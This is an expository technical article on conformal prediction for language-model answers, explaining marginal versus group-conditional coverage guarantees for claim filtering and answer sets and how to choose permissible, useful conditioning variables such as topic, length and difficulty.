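# Choosing the conditioning variables for coverage guarantees on language-model answers

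## Coverage guarantees for language-model answers and the groups they average over

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods, dating from the late 1990s, that attach a probability guarantee to the outputs of a predictive model. Much of its appeal is that it makes few assumptions, so the model can be a black box and the data can have any distribution. The user supplies a tolerated error rate α and a *calibration set* of past cases whose outputs somebody has already judged. The method computes a threshold from those cases and applies it to new ones, so that the outputs meet a stated criterion with probability at least 1−α. The probability of meeting the criterion is called the *coverage*.

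For a language model, the criterion might be that an answer contains no false claim. A guarantee of 90% coverage then describes an average over all the prompts in some population (*marginal coverage*), not any individual answer, and coverage can be much lower on medical questions or on questions in Welsh. Anyone who wants the guarantee to hold for particular kinds of prompt has to choose a *conditioning variable*, a label or number computed for each prompt that the guarantee will depend on, because the mathematics doesn't determine which variable to use.

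### Claim filtering and answer sets

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, worked with long answers, such as short biographies, that mix true and invented statements. They had GPT-4 split each answer into claims and gave each claim a confidence score. Their best score came from sampling five more answers to the same prompt and counting how many contained the claim. Their method, *claim filtering*, deletes every claim whose score falls below a threshold and merges the rest into a shorter answer.

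An answer's *conformity score* is the lowest threshold at which the output becomes acceptable and stays acceptable at all higher thresholds. Suppose an answer has four claims with confidences 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and only the claim at 0.4 is false. Any threshold above 0.4 removes it, along with the true claim at 0.2, so the conformity score is 0.4 (strictly, just above). If the claim at 0.9 were false instead, the output would be acceptable only after deleting the whole answer. An answer with no false claims needs no filtering and gets the lowest possible score. Someone has to judge the claims before these scores can be computed, so calibration sets are expensive and often small.

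Short answers leave little to delete, so the usual approach is to return several candidates. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, sample up to 20 answers per prompt and have a second model, the verifier, grade each one, with lower grades for better answers. The *answer set* contains every candidate whose grade is at or below the threshold, and it meets the criterion when at least one member is correct. The conformity score is the lowest grade among the correct candidates. If no sampled candidate is correct, the answer set cannot meet the criterion at any threshold.

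A higher threshold is therefore always safer, and a prompt counts as covered when the threshold is at least as high as its conformity score. Raising the threshold deletes more claims when the method filters an answer, and lengthens the list when it returns candidate answers. The criterion can also be adjusted. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) allowed up to three false claims in a biography because they wanted the guarantees to leave some text on every topic.

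### From scores to a threshold

The guarantee assumes that the calibration prompts and the new prompt are exchangeable, meaning they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Prompts drawn independently from one population satisfy this assumption, but it fails if the calibration prompts were collected in January and users in June ask about different things.

If the scores are exchangeable, the new prompt's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n+1 scores (the n calibration scores and its own). *Split conformal prediction* therefore sets the threshold at the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest calibration score, where the brackets mean rounding up. The method is called "split" because it keeps the calibration data separate from any data used to build the model or the confidences.

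Suppose nine judged prompts have scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, and the target is 80%. The threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.70, because 80% of ten is eight. The nine scores leave ten gaps into which a tenth prompt's score is equally likely to fall, and eight of those gaps lie below 0.70. The tenth score therefore has an 80% chance of falling below the threshold, whatever the model is and however bad the confidences are. Bad confidences instead affect how much of the answer the filter deletes.

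For a 95% target, the same nine prompts are too few. The formula requires the tenth smallest of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so the threshold becomes infinite and the filter deletes everything. A 90% target needs at least nine calibration prompts, and a 95% target needs at least nineteen. These minimums are easy to meet for a whole population, but they matter when each of many small groups needs its own threshold. If the number of calibration prompts, n, meets the minimum and no scores are tied, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1).

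Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on 50 prompts from each of three datasets, checking every claim by hand. On the biographies, GPT-4's raw answers were free of false claims between 25% and 30% of the time. Filtering raised that to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. Average coverage was close to the target over 1,000 random splits of each dataset into calibration and test halves.

Coverage on individual splits tracked it much less closely, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of that is measurement noise, since a rate of 80% estimated on 25 independent prompts has a standard error of 8 points. But some of it is real, because the guarantee also averages over random draws of the calibration set. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that with probability 1−δ, the threshold computed from a single calibration set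 has coverage of at least 1−α−√(ln(1/δ)/2n). For a 90% target and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 86% with 1,000 calibration prompts and about 78% with 100. Vovk calls the inequality somewhat crude, and a sharper version exists, but the guarantee for a single calibration set is still weaker when the set is small.

### What the average hides

Suppose coverage is 90% overall, and suppose that 70% of the prompts are easy ones on which it reaches 95%. The coverage c of the remaining 30% has to satisfy

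0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × c = 0.90,

which gives c = 0.235/0.30, or about 78%. More than one in five of the harder prompts gets an answer with a false claim left in it, against one in twenty of the easy ones. Nothing has malfunctioned; the guarantee holds exactly as stated.

The smaller a group is, the further its coverage can fall below the target. When the target is 1−α, a group that makes up a share p of all prompts can have coverage as low as 1−α/p. With a 90% target, a group of 30% can have coverage as low as 67%, and a group of 10% can have no coverage at all. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients on average but wrong for every patient under 25.

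The single threshold causes this because conformity scores are high on prompts where the model states its false claims confidently. A threshold set for the whole population is therefore too low for those prompts and higher than necessary for the rest. Ye and colleagues measured this effect for answer sets, using one global threshold and grouping prompts by difficulty.

| Data | Target coverage | Overall coverage | Coverage in the worst group |
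|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated prompts, ten difficulty bins | 90% | 90.2% | 57.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), five difficulty bins | 95% | 95.1% | 79.9% |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions), two groups | 75% | 74.9% | 56.7% |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Even when every group's true coverage meets the target, the lowest measured coverage among several groups tends to fall below it by chance. On GSM8K, the worst-group figure had a standard deviation of 6.5 points across random splits, though a gap of 15 points is still hard to attribute to noise. The simulated result is very stable (a standard deviation of 1.4 points), but Ye and colleagues built the difficulty effect into the simulation. They chose the combination of features that defines the TriviaQA groups because it worked best, and a grouping found by search tends to show a large gap. For claim filtering, Cherian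 and colleagues found similarly uneven coverage in biographies, where it varied with how many views the subject's Wikipedia page had.

Answers to the easy prompts also lose true claims, because at 95% coverage the filter is stricter with them than a 90% target requires. The claims left at a 90% target may already be few. On medical questions, Cherian and colleagues found that filtering to that target with the repetition-based confidence left only 24% of the original claims.

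### Why no method can cover every single prompt

Without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual prompt only if its outputs are nearly worthless. Vovk proved this in a version of an earlier result by Lei and Wasserman.

Roughly, the argument compares two worlds that differ only in how the model behaves on a tiny neighbourhood of prompts around some prompt x. The model's answers there are fine in the first world but contain false claims at every level of confidence in the second. If the neighbourhood is small enough, a calibration set of n prompts will almost certainly include nothing from it, so the data look the same in both worlds. A guarantee without assumptions has to hold in both, so the method must treat x as if the second world were the real one. The same applies to practically every other prompt.

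For numerical predictions, the consequence is intervals of infinite expected length. For classification, the prediction set must include, on average, at least a share 1−α of all possible labels. The counterpart in claim filtering would be an unusable filter that deletes the entire answer 90% of the time and publishes it unchanged otherwise. Its coverage is at least 90% on every prompt.

Strictly, the theorem concerns inputs that each have probability zero, such as continuous measurements. Prompts are finite strings, so any prompt that can occur has positive probability, and Vovk points out that one can calibrate on repeats of the identical input. For text, this works only when the same prompts recur often. A help desk that receives the same forty questions all day could collect enough judged answers to each, but a general assistant may never see a given prompt twice. Conditional coverage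 also becomes attainable in the limit of unlimited data if the behaviour of the scores changes smoothly from one prompt to its neighbours. The guarantee then depends on that smoothness, which is difficult to verify for a language model.

Barber and colleagues examined a compromise that requires coverage of 1−α in every group making up at least a share δ of the population. Raising the marginal target to 1−αδ achieves this, because even if every failure lands in one group of share δ, that group's failure rate is only α. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this means running the filter at 99% for all prompts, which deletes many more claims. Their main theorem is that no method does essentially better, measured by the size of the outputs. The requirement covers arbitrary collections of prompts that no one would name, even those that happen to gather the failures together.

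The idea can work if the list of groups is shorter, and Barber and colleagues worked out roughly how short it must be. They use the VC dimension, a standard measure of how freely a family of sets can pick out subsets of points. With n judged prompts, if the VC dimension (in a version that must hold for almost all sets of points) reaches 2n+2, the blunt solution is again the best available, at least when the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data. If the VC dimension is far below δn/log²n, useful outputs are possible. For example, suppose the groups are all the half-spaces of an embedding space, where each text's meaning is represented by a long list of numbers and a half-space is everything on one side of a flat cut. In 1,000 dimensions this family has VC dimension 1,001, which is above the 2n+2 limit of 802 for 400 judged prompts. A dozen groups fixed in advance would be well under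 that limit.

### Guarantees for a list of groups

The most direct way to state the choice is to write down a list of groups and require, for each group G on it,

P(covered | X in G) = 1−α,

where X stands for the prompt and whatever features one computes from it. This is *group-conditional coverage*. Membership has to be computable when a new prompt arrives, before anyone has judged its answer.

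If the groups do not overlap, the method is to run split conformal prediction separately in each group, using only that group's calibration prompts to compute its threshold. Vovk proved that the guarantee then holds within every group. His motivating case was a predictor with a 5% error rate overall, but 10% for men and 0% for women, and he remarked that both could be unhappy with the 5% figure. The drawback is that each group needs enough calibration data of its own. With eight judged prompts, a group can meet a 90% guarantee only by deleting everything, and a group with 100 is subject to the wide swings described earlier.

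Real groups overlap, though. A medical question in Spanish belongs to both the medical and Spanish groups, but it needs a single threshold. Using the higher of the two groups' thresholds is safe but more conservative than necessary. In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) instead fit a threshold that is a sum of contributions, for example 0.5 for every question, plus 0.2 if it is medical and 0.1 if it is in Spanish. They choose the contributions jointly so that each group reaches the target coverage.

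Their method guarantees coverage of at least 1−α in every listed group. When the scores have a continuous distribution, the excess over the target in a group G is at most

(number of groups) / ((n+1) × P(X in G)).

With ten groups, 5,000 calibration prompts and a group that holds a tenth of the population, the limit on excess coverage is 2 percentage points. With twenty groups, 1,000 prompts and a group that holds a twentieth, it is 40 points, which is too loose to be useful. The lower bound holds in both cases, so using many small groups does not let extra false claims through, but it can reduce retention, the share of the original claims that is kept. A randomised version of the method removes the excess and makes coverage exact on average, though each group's threshold still depends on which prompts are drawn for calibration.

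### Guarantees for a class of functions

Gibbs and colleagues derive the group guarantee from something more general. They choose a class F of functions of the prompt and require

E[f(X) × (1{covered} − (1−α))] = 0 for every f in F.

Here 1{covered} equals 1 if the prompt is covered and 0 if not. With a 90% target, each covered prompt adds 0.1 × f(X) to the average and each uncovered one subtracts 0.9 × f(X). The average must be zero for every weighting f in the class.

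If F contains every (measurable) function, the condition is equivalent to exact coverage at each individual prompt, and the impossibility result applies. If F contains only constants, what remains is marginal coverage. Everything of practical interest lies in between. Group-conditional coverage comes from letting F consist of group indicators, functions equal to 1 inside a group and 0 outside, together with their weighted sums. Put the indicator of G into the condition and it becomes

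P(covered and X in G) − (1−α) × P(X in G) = 0.

Dividing by P(X in G) gives P(covered | X in G) = 1−α, the group guarantee. The derivation does not require the groups to be disjoint. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes the function-class condition as a partial way around the impossibility result and lists group-conditional validity as a further option.

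The threshold comes from quantile regression, which fits the level below which a chosen fraction of the scores should fall, given the features. Gibbs and colleagues include the new prompt in the fit with a trial value for its unknown score. At the best fit, moving the threshold slightly in the direction of any f in F neither improves nor worsens the fit. Across the n+1 prompts, this balance is the condition above, up to a small correction for scores that lie exactly on the fitted threshold. Exchangeability then extends the condition to the new prompt. The functions in F are therefore both the weightings under which coverage must balance and the only ways the threshold can vary from prompt to prompt.

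### What a continuous feature buys

F can also contain quantities that vary by degrees, such as prompt length. For a non-negative f, the condition amounts to coverage of 1−α in a reweighted population, where each prompt's chance of being drawn is multiplied by f. With length in F, coverage is 90% for prompts drawn with probability proportional to their length. If F also includes a constant, coverage is also 90% for prompts drawn in the ordinary way. Coverage at a particular length can still be above or below 90%.

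Both averages can be 90% while coverage at a particular length is poor. Suppose a third of the prompts are 100 words long, a third 200 and a third 300, with coverage of 95%, 80% and 95%. The plain average is 90%, and the average weighted by length is (1×95 + 2×80 + 3×95)/6, which is also 90%. The guarantee holds, but the 200-word prompts fail twice as often as they should. The linear term does rule out a steady rise or fall in coverage as prompts get longer.

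Adding the square of the length to F would expose this pattern, since the average weighted by squared length is 90.7%. It would also force coverage to 90% at each length if only three lengths were possible, but not if there were thousands. Ye and colleagues used a class of this kind on GSM8K, consisting of a constant, an estimate of difficulty and its square. Coverage in the worst of their five difficulty bins rose from 79.9% to 88.5%, against a target of 95%. Some of the remaining shortfall will be due to chance, since the lowest of five noisy estimates tends to be too low, but a quadratic class does not guarantee 95% in each bin.

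A weighting that peaks at one value of a feature and falls away on both sides brings the guarantee closer to coverage at that value. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) works this out for a single chosen centre. The guarantee approaches conditional coverage as the peak narrows, and a new centre requires a new calculation. Dividing the feature into bands and treating each as a group is cruder but easier to explain, and coverage can still vary inside a band.

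The reweighting is also useful when the mix of prompts is likely to change. If longer prompts become more common after deployment, in proportion to a function in F, coverage stays at or above the target, provided the model's behaviour on any given prompt stays the same. This guarantee does not extend to shifts outside F, and F cannot be expanded to include every possible shift. Once F has as many free terms as there are prompts in the fit, the regression can match every score exactly, including any trial value for the new one, and the filter again deletes everything.

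## Which variables are permissible and which are useful

Since F has to stay small, the first step is to screen the candidate variables. A variable is *permissible* if the guarantee still holds when the threshold depends on it. That requires three things. The operator must be able to compute the variable for a new prompt before anyone judges the answer. The operator must compute it the same way for calibration prompts and new ones. Whoever defines the variable must not look at the calibration labels first, which are the judgements that will later set the threshold.

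The first letter of a prompt meets all three conditions but is almost certainly not useful. A variable is *useful* if a single threshold gives lower coverage for some of its values than for others.

### Groups built from the outcome

*Label leakage* means forming groups using information about whether the answer was correct, when that information is unavailable for a new prompt or comes from the calibration labels. The most obvious case is grouping answers by the number of false claims they contain.

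Conditioning on whether the unfiltered answer contains a false claim gives no clue about which prompts are at risk, although it looks like an excellent choice on past data. Suppose 60% of the unfiltered answers contain no false claim, and coverage after filtering is 90%. An answer with no false claims is covered whatever the filter does, so all the failures are among the other 40%, where coverage is 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 75%. Any model with those two rates would show the same gap between the groups.

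The number of false claims in an answer can't be used to choose a group's threshold for a new prompt, because nobody knows that number when the prompt arrives. Applying the highest group threshold to every prompt would restore the guarantee, but it would filter every answer as strictly as those in the worst group. The total number of claims is a permissible substitute, because the operator can count claims without knowing which are true.

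### Groups built from the reference answer

Many human and automatic judges decide whether an answer is correct by comparing it with a reference answer. Benchmark files store that reference next to the question, which makes it easy to form groups such as "questions whose correct answer is no". This leak is less obvious than counting false claims, because the reference alone doesn't show whether the model was right. But a user's question comes without a reference, so the operator again can't pick a threshold. Sometimes the prompt contains the same information, and the operator can group on its wording instead. For example, a question that begins "In what year" asks for a date.

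The medical data that Cherian and colleagues used include a split of this kind. In K-QA, one of their sources, physicians wrote the answers to 201 questions and a language model wrote the reference answers for the rest. Reporting results separately for the two parts, as their plots do, is reasonable, but the split would fail as a conditioning variable because a new question belongs to neither part. A difference in measured coverage between the parts could also come from the quality of the reference answers rather than from the model being tested.

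Multiple-choice questions are an exception. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) defines groups on pairs of an input and a possible label, and proves that coverage is valid within each group when each is calibrated separately. For a question with four options, the method takes each option in turn, assumes it is correct, finds the group the question would then belong to, and keeps the option if it passes that group's threshold. The correct option is tested against the threshold of the question's actual group, so coverage holds within that group. This works because the method can try every possible answer, which is impossible for free text.

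### Computing the variable in the same way before and after launch

A permissible idea can fail through its implementation. Suppose annotators label 40% of the calibration prompts as medical, and calibration gives a threshold of 0.8 for medical prompts and 0.5 for the others. After launch, a classifier assigns the labels instead, and it misses a quarter of the medical questions, which therefore get the threshold of 0.5. If that threshold covers only 60% of them, and coverage is 90% on the other medical questions, coverage over all medical questions is

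0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% = 82.5%.

Overall coverage also falls, to 0.4 × 82.5% + 0.6 × 90% = 87%. Even the marginal guarantee fails, because the calibration pairs of label and score are no longer exchangeable with the new pair.

If the classifier had also labelled the calibration prompts, the guarantee would have held however many mistakes it made. But the guarantee would have applied to the questions the classifier labels medical, so coverage on truly medical questions could still have been below 90%.

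According to the review *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a variable may depend on the whole collection of prompts as long as it treats them all alike, so that their order does not matter. "Longer than the median of all n+1 prompts" satisfies this rule, but "longer than the median calibration prompt" does not quite, because the new prompt does not affect the cut-off. The hard group that Ye and colleagues built from verifier losses and answer entropy on TriviaQA has the same problem, because its cut-off is a percentile of the calibration data. With thousands of calibration prompts, leaving out the new one has a negligible effect, and taking the cut-off from separate data removes the problem.

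The asymmetry does matter when a variable can pick out individual calibration prompts, for example when clusters fitted to the calibration texts are so fine that each contains only one or two of them. In *Filtering with Confidence*, Wu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) avoided this when filtering machine-written additions to 853 descriptions of medical symptoms. They represented each description as a mixture of topics inferred from its words. They fitted the topic model to all 853 texts without using any judgements, and gave no special role to the 100 texts that supplied judged additions for calibration.

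### Groups tuned on the calibration labels

If someone forms a group after seeing which calibration prompts scored low, the group's calibration scores are skewed low. The new prompt's score wasn't selected this way, so it tends to rank too high among them, and the rank argument behind split conformal prediction fails.

Choosing groups after seeing their calibration scores can greatly reduce coverage, even if each candidate group would be permissible if fixed in advance. Suppose a service has ten topics that behave identically, with 19 independent calibration prompts in each. For a 90% target, each topic's threshold is its eighteenth smallest score, and coverage in any one topic fixed in advance averages 90%. If the developer looks at the ten thresholds, keeps a separate threshold only for the topic where it is lowest, and pools the other nine topics, true coverage in the chosen topic will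 be below about 79% in half of all such attempts. If the developer instead singles out the topic with the highest threshold, coverage in that topic tends to exceed 90%, but removing its high scores from the pool makes the threshold for the other nine slightly too low.

Statisticians have studied the same problem for other choices. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) concerns users who pick the error rate after seeing the data, which voids the usual guarantee. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) concerns users who choose among several predictive models, where avoiding selection bias requires a different construction, similar to full conformal prediction. In *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025), the rule that selects a predictor may depend on the new input, but given that input it must be independent of the calibration data. The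 same argument about ranks applies to the choice of groups, though none of these papers covers that choice.

The threshold depends on the calibration labels. In the quantile regression described earlier, the data determine how much each listed variable adds to the threshold, which is legitimate because the fit treats the new prompt the same way as the calibration prompts. But the list of variables, the number of clusters, the cut-offs between bands and any other tunable setting must be fixed beforehand.

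Labels can still guide the choice if they come from a separate *discovery set* of judged prompts that are not used to set the threshold. Cherian and colleagues set aside 1,421 medical questions to learn a better confidence score and to estimate what target each question could support, then calibrated and tested on the rest. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, learned the variable itself. They used 30% of their data to train a small neural network that predicts from a prompt's embedding how strict the filter needs to be, 40% to set a common correction to those predictions, and 30% for testing. The formal guarantee is still marginal, but coverage within categories improved in their experiments.

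If the network had been trained on the calibration prompts and had memorised them, its predictions would match the calibration scores perfectly, and the correction would change nothing. The threshold for a new prompt would then be roughly the score of its nearest calibration prompt. If the two prompts' scores have the same distribution, the new score would be higher half the time, so coverage would be about 50%.

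### Difficulty scores that contain the label

Leakage is hardest to notice in variables called "difficulty". Suppose a team runs its model ten times on each calibration question, has the attempts judged, and records the share that were correct. Grouping questions by this share means grouping them by the outcome. If the answer set consists of the same ten attempts, coverage in the group with no correct attempts is zero by construction. Using ten fresh attempts would avoid that circularity, but the share would still be unavailable for a new question because nobody would have judged its attempts yet.

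If the questions come from a fixed bank, as in a tutoring system that asks the same exercises every term, the team can record how often the model has solved each one and use that frequency as a variable, provided that it is computed from attempts not used for calibration. For open-ended traffic, the team can train a predictor of difficulty on the discovery set and apply it to the text of each new prompt.

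A conditioning variable can also come from an automatic grade that needs no reference answer. On GSM8K, Ye and colleagues defined difficulty as the average loss that the verifier assigned to the first five sampled answers. The verifier can grade a new question's answers as soon as they are sampled. Its grades are correlated with correctness, as they should be, but they are not the calibration labels. However, if the verifier had trained on the calibration questions and their solutions, it would grade those answers more accurately than answers to new questions. The difficulty values for the two sets would then not be comparable, even though the same code computed them.

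### Variables that use the response

Some variables, such as a prompt's topic, language and length, are fixed before the model writes anything, while others depend on what it writes. On their medical questions, Cherian and colleagues let the threshold depend on the character counts of the prompt and the response, and on the mean and standard deviation of the claims' confidences. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assigns groups using a function of both the prompt and the generated claims. Its theorem guarantees coverage in each group if the calibration documents and the new document are exchangeable, where a document consists of a prompt, its claims and their labels.

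Variables computed from the response, such as its length, are permissible because the response exists before anyone judges it. The guarantee then applies to pairs of a prompt and a response. For example, "90% of answers longer than 300 words contain no false claim" does not put a question in a fixed group, because the model may give it a long answer on one occasion and a short one on another.

When a coverage guarantee is conditioned on a property of the model's responses, such as length, the population it covers changes with the model's instructions and sampling settings. If the operator adds an instruction to be concise, most long answers become short. The answers that remain long are to questions that need the space, and these may fail more often. Changing the temperature, which controls how much sampled answers vary, could also move questions between difficulty bands based on five samples.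 Either change requires recalibration, even if the conditioning variable uses only the prompt, because the conformity scores also depend on the responses. After recalibration, a guarantee for medical questions still covers the same questions, but a guarantee for long answers covers a different set.

Repeated sampling causes a similar problem. If an application regenerates answers until one falls in a group with a lenient threshold, the published answers no longer resemble the calibration answers.

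The number of claims left *after* filtering is not a permissible conditioning variable, even though it is visible before anyone judges the result. It depends on the threshold, which depends on the calibration labels. The restriction matters because users tend to apply the guarantee to the answers they see. Suppose coverage is 90% and the filter deletes every claim in 30% of answers. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as covered. Among the answers that still have text, coverage is only 60/70, or about 86%.

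### Low accuracy and undercoverage

The natural first guess is to condition on the topics where the model makes the most mistakes. But the guarantee concerns mistakes that survive the filter, and their frequency is a product:

share of answers with an error × share of those answers that the filter fails to clean up.

Suppose a service reaches 90% coverage over all its traffic, and three of its many topics look like this:

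| Topic | Answers with an error before filtering | Share of those cleaned up | Answers with an error after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Five sixths | 10% |
| B | 20% | Half | 10% |
| C | 20% | None | 20% |

The model is by far the least accurate on topic A, yet A has exactly the coverage promised. Topics B and C have the same accuracy, but C fails twice as often as B. Grouping by accuracy would separate A, which needs no change, and put B and C together. If B and C have equal traffic, their joint failure rate is 15%, and raising their common threshold could bring it down to 10% with, say, B at 4% and C at 16%. The group guarantee would then hold while C remained undercovered, so the conditioning variable should be one that separates C from B.

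This pattern can arise whenever the model is confidently wrong. A model asked about an obscure person may invent a different birthplace each time, so a confidence score based on repetition is low and the filter removes the claim. But if a drug's recommended dose changed last year, the model may repeat the old dose in every sample. The useful variables predict errors like the outdated dose, which the confidence score misses.

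Low accuracy is still a reasonable first sign of poor coverage. Coverage was also poor for the rarely viewed subjects in Cherian and colleagues' biographies and for the difficult prompts that Ye and colleagues tested. But low accuracy isn't sufficient evidence of poor coverage. Establishing that requires comparing failure rates between groups after filtering, with statistical checks on held-out data to rule out chance.

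Rubashevskii and colleagues generated 300 texts in each of eight categories and calibrated one threshold jointly on two of them, inventions and landmarks. Overall coverage met the target, but the threshold overcovered inventions and undercovered landmarks. They chose this pair because the two categories had very different distributions of conformity scores, so the result illustrates how such differences cause uneven coverage but provides little evidence about how large the gap would be between two typical categories.

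An answer's length can matter even when all claims are equally reliable. Suppose each claim that passes the filter has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with five remaining claims then contains an error 4.9% of the time, and one with thirty claims 26% of the time. The number of claims is therefore a promising variable when the filter applies a threshold to each claim separately. It should be less useful with the method of Noh and colleagues, which multiplies the estimated probabilities of the retained claims and so already accounts for their number. A variable's usefulness depends on the confidence score used with it, so a team that replaces the score should repeat the comparison.

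Conditioning on topic C also removes true claims. The topic's errors all have confidences above the current threshold, so the threshold must rise until it removes enough of them, along with any true claims that have lower confidence. If little text survives, a better remedy may be a confidence score that assigns lower confidence to these errors.

### Stability, cost, meaning and gaming

Several permissible variables may turn out to be useful, and practical considerations then help to decide among them.

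One consideration in choosing a variable is whether it will keep its meaning. Cherian and colleagues grouped biographies by the number of page views in January 2023. An operator using such a variable today would have to keep the old counts or update them for both the calibration prompts and new prompts. Labels from a hosted classifier or embedding model can also change meaning, because the provider can update the model without notice. Saving the version used for calibration is an easy precaution. A group's failure rate can also change while its definition stays the same, for instance when the operator replaces the language model. The operator then needs new judged answers.

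Conditioning variables differ widely in how much computation they need. Prompt length needs almost none. The difficulty measure that Ye and colleagues used on GSM8K needs five sampled answers and a verifier with 72 billion parameters for every question. That computation is easier to justify in a system that already samples and grades several answers. The mean and standard deviation of the confidences need almost no extra computation once the filter has computed the confidences. Collecting judged data for each additional group often takes more resources than computing the variable.

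A hospital can understand a guarantee for a named group such as medical questions, but a guarantee for cluster 17, or for answers in the top fifth of average verifier loss, means very little to anyone outside the development team. Such a variable can still be worth including if conditioning on it reveals failures that the named groups miss. The operator can publish the guarantee for the named groups and use the guarantee for the other variable as an internal safeguard.

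Finally, a variable is risky if people can change its value to get a more lenient filter. If users choose the topic from a menu and discover that "general knowledge" keeps more of the answer than "medicine", some will file medical questions under general knowledge. The questions under each label then differ from those used in calibration, so exchangeability fails and coverage can fall below the target. A classifier that reads the prompt is harder to mislead, though rewording may still work. Developers can similarly exploit response length by instructing the model to write shorter answers, which can move the answers into a group with a lower threshold. Recalibrating after every change to the instructions prevents this.

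## Topic, domain, source and language labels

The easiest conditioning variables to explain are labels that already have names, such as a question's topic (medicine or tax), source (a patient portal or a public website) and language (Spanish or Welsh). These labels are usually permissible because someone can attach them before anyone judges the answer. It is much less certain that they separate well-covered prompts from badly covered ones.

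### Where topic labels come from

The user can choose a topic from a menu, or the product can imply one, as when a pharmacy treats everything typed into its chat window as a medication question. Keyword rules are another easy way to assign topics. Teams also ask a model to assign them, which creates other problems.

Conditioning on topic also requires deciding where one topic ends and the next begins. In a school subject, the curriculum provides these boundaries. *Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) proposes a method that returns a set of possible misconceptions behind a pupil's wrong answer in algebra, with a separate threshold for each curriculum unit, such as equations with fractions or quadratic functions. A fixed mapping assigns every exercise to one unit, so there are no borderline cases, and teachers already know what the units mean. Xu and Yu prove the usual group guarantee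 but report no measured coverage. They withdrew their performance tables because the script behind them assigned the numbers directly.

A general assistant has no curriculum to supply topic labels. Noh and colleagues sorted medical questions by what the user wants, using key phrases. Phrases such as "what is", "symptom" and "treatment" mark a request for information. "What does it mean" and "should I worry" mark a request for interpretation, and "should I", "can I take" and "how to" mark a request for advice on what to do. Anyone can audit such a rule by reading it, and it gives the same question the same label every time. But "Should I worry about this rash?" matches both "should I worry" and "should I", so its label depends on which rule runs first. "What is the treatment for gout?" and "How to treat gout" get different labels, although the same answer would serve both.

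Dataset files sometimes record a topic. For ExpertQA, 484 specialists from 32 fields wrote questions from their own work, and the metadata give the field of each question. Noh and colleagues merged the fields into three domains, putting chemistry and psychology with medicine, and engineering with physics and astronomy. Everything else went into a domain called "Common", which has little meaning as a topic. A group with equal numbers of legal and historical questions would meet a 90% target even if coverage were 80% for the legal questions and 100% for the historical ones. A real user's question also has no metadata, so the operator would have to ask the user for the topic or run a classifier, and label the calibration prompts in the same way.

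Some prompts belong to two topics. "Can I claim my wheelchair against tax?" is about both disability and tax. The method of Gibbs and colleagues accepts overlapping groups, so the prompt can carry both labels, but the guarantees for the two topics do not extend to the overlap. If there are 1,000 medical questions and 1,000 tax questions, with 50 questions in both groups, a 90% target allows 100 failures in each topic, so all 50 mixed questions could fail without breaking either guarantee. Adding the mixed questions as a third group fixes this if there are enough to calibrate on.

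### Coverage by intent and by domain

Noh and colleagues tested their groupings on 2,000 answers from each of three datasets, using 1,500 for calibration and 500 for testing, and averaged the results over 30 trials. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written most of the answers, which came with the datasets. The filters they compared included Mohri and Hashimoto's, which applies a single threshold to every answer.

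They divided the medical questions by intent, the ExpertQA questions by domain, and a set of biographies by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. They also divided all three datasets by an index of "false-claim risk", computed from the text alone. The index rises with response length, lists, numbers, and words such as "always" and "never", and falls with phrases such as "according to". The table shows coverage under the single threshold for a target of 80%.

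| Answers | Grouping | Coverage in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Intent: information, interpretation, action | 81%, 80%, 79% |
| Medical | Text-based risk: low, medium, high | 84%, 83%, 73% |
| Biographies | Page views: low, medium, high | 74%, 84%, 85% |
| Biographies | Text-based risk: low, medium, high | 81%, 81%, 81% |
| ExpertQA | Domain: biology and medicine, technology and science, common | 92%, 91%, 90% |
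| ExpertQA | Text-based risk: low, medium, high | 95%, 91%, 87% |

Intent made almost no difference to coverage. Noh and colleagues give no group sizes, but if the three intents were equally common, each group would hold about 670 of the 2,000 questions. The difference between two groups would then have a standard error of about 2 points, and repeating the trials on the same questions can't reduce it much further. The 2-point gap between information and action could therefore easily be chance. Yet grouping the same medical answers by the risk index showed a gap of 11 points, so a team that had checked only intent would have missed it and concluded that coverage was even.

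The gaps shrink as the target rises. The gap between the least and most viewed biographies was 11 points at an 80% target, 4 points at 90% and 1 point at 95%. Some shrinkage is expected, because there are only a quarter as many failures to distribute unevenly at a 95% target as at 80%.

The ExpertQA rows are weak evidence about domains. Coverage under the single threshold was 91% whether the target was 80%, 90% or 95%, so the threshold was evidently not controlling coverage. This could happen if many claims were tied at the highest possible confidence and the threshold could not go above that value.

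There is also reason for caution about the medical rows, because the single-threshold filter kept only 6% of the medical claims at the 80% target. Noh and colleagues' proposed method kept 71%, and a filter that keeps so much more text may fail on different questions. Their method multiplies confidences from three language models (Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3), filters by the product, and gives each group its own threshold. With this method, coverage was between 78% and 82% in every intent and domain group. But they changed the confidences, the filtering rule and the thresholds together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the separate thresholds contributed. A direct test would run the new filter with one threshold for all intents, and then with three.

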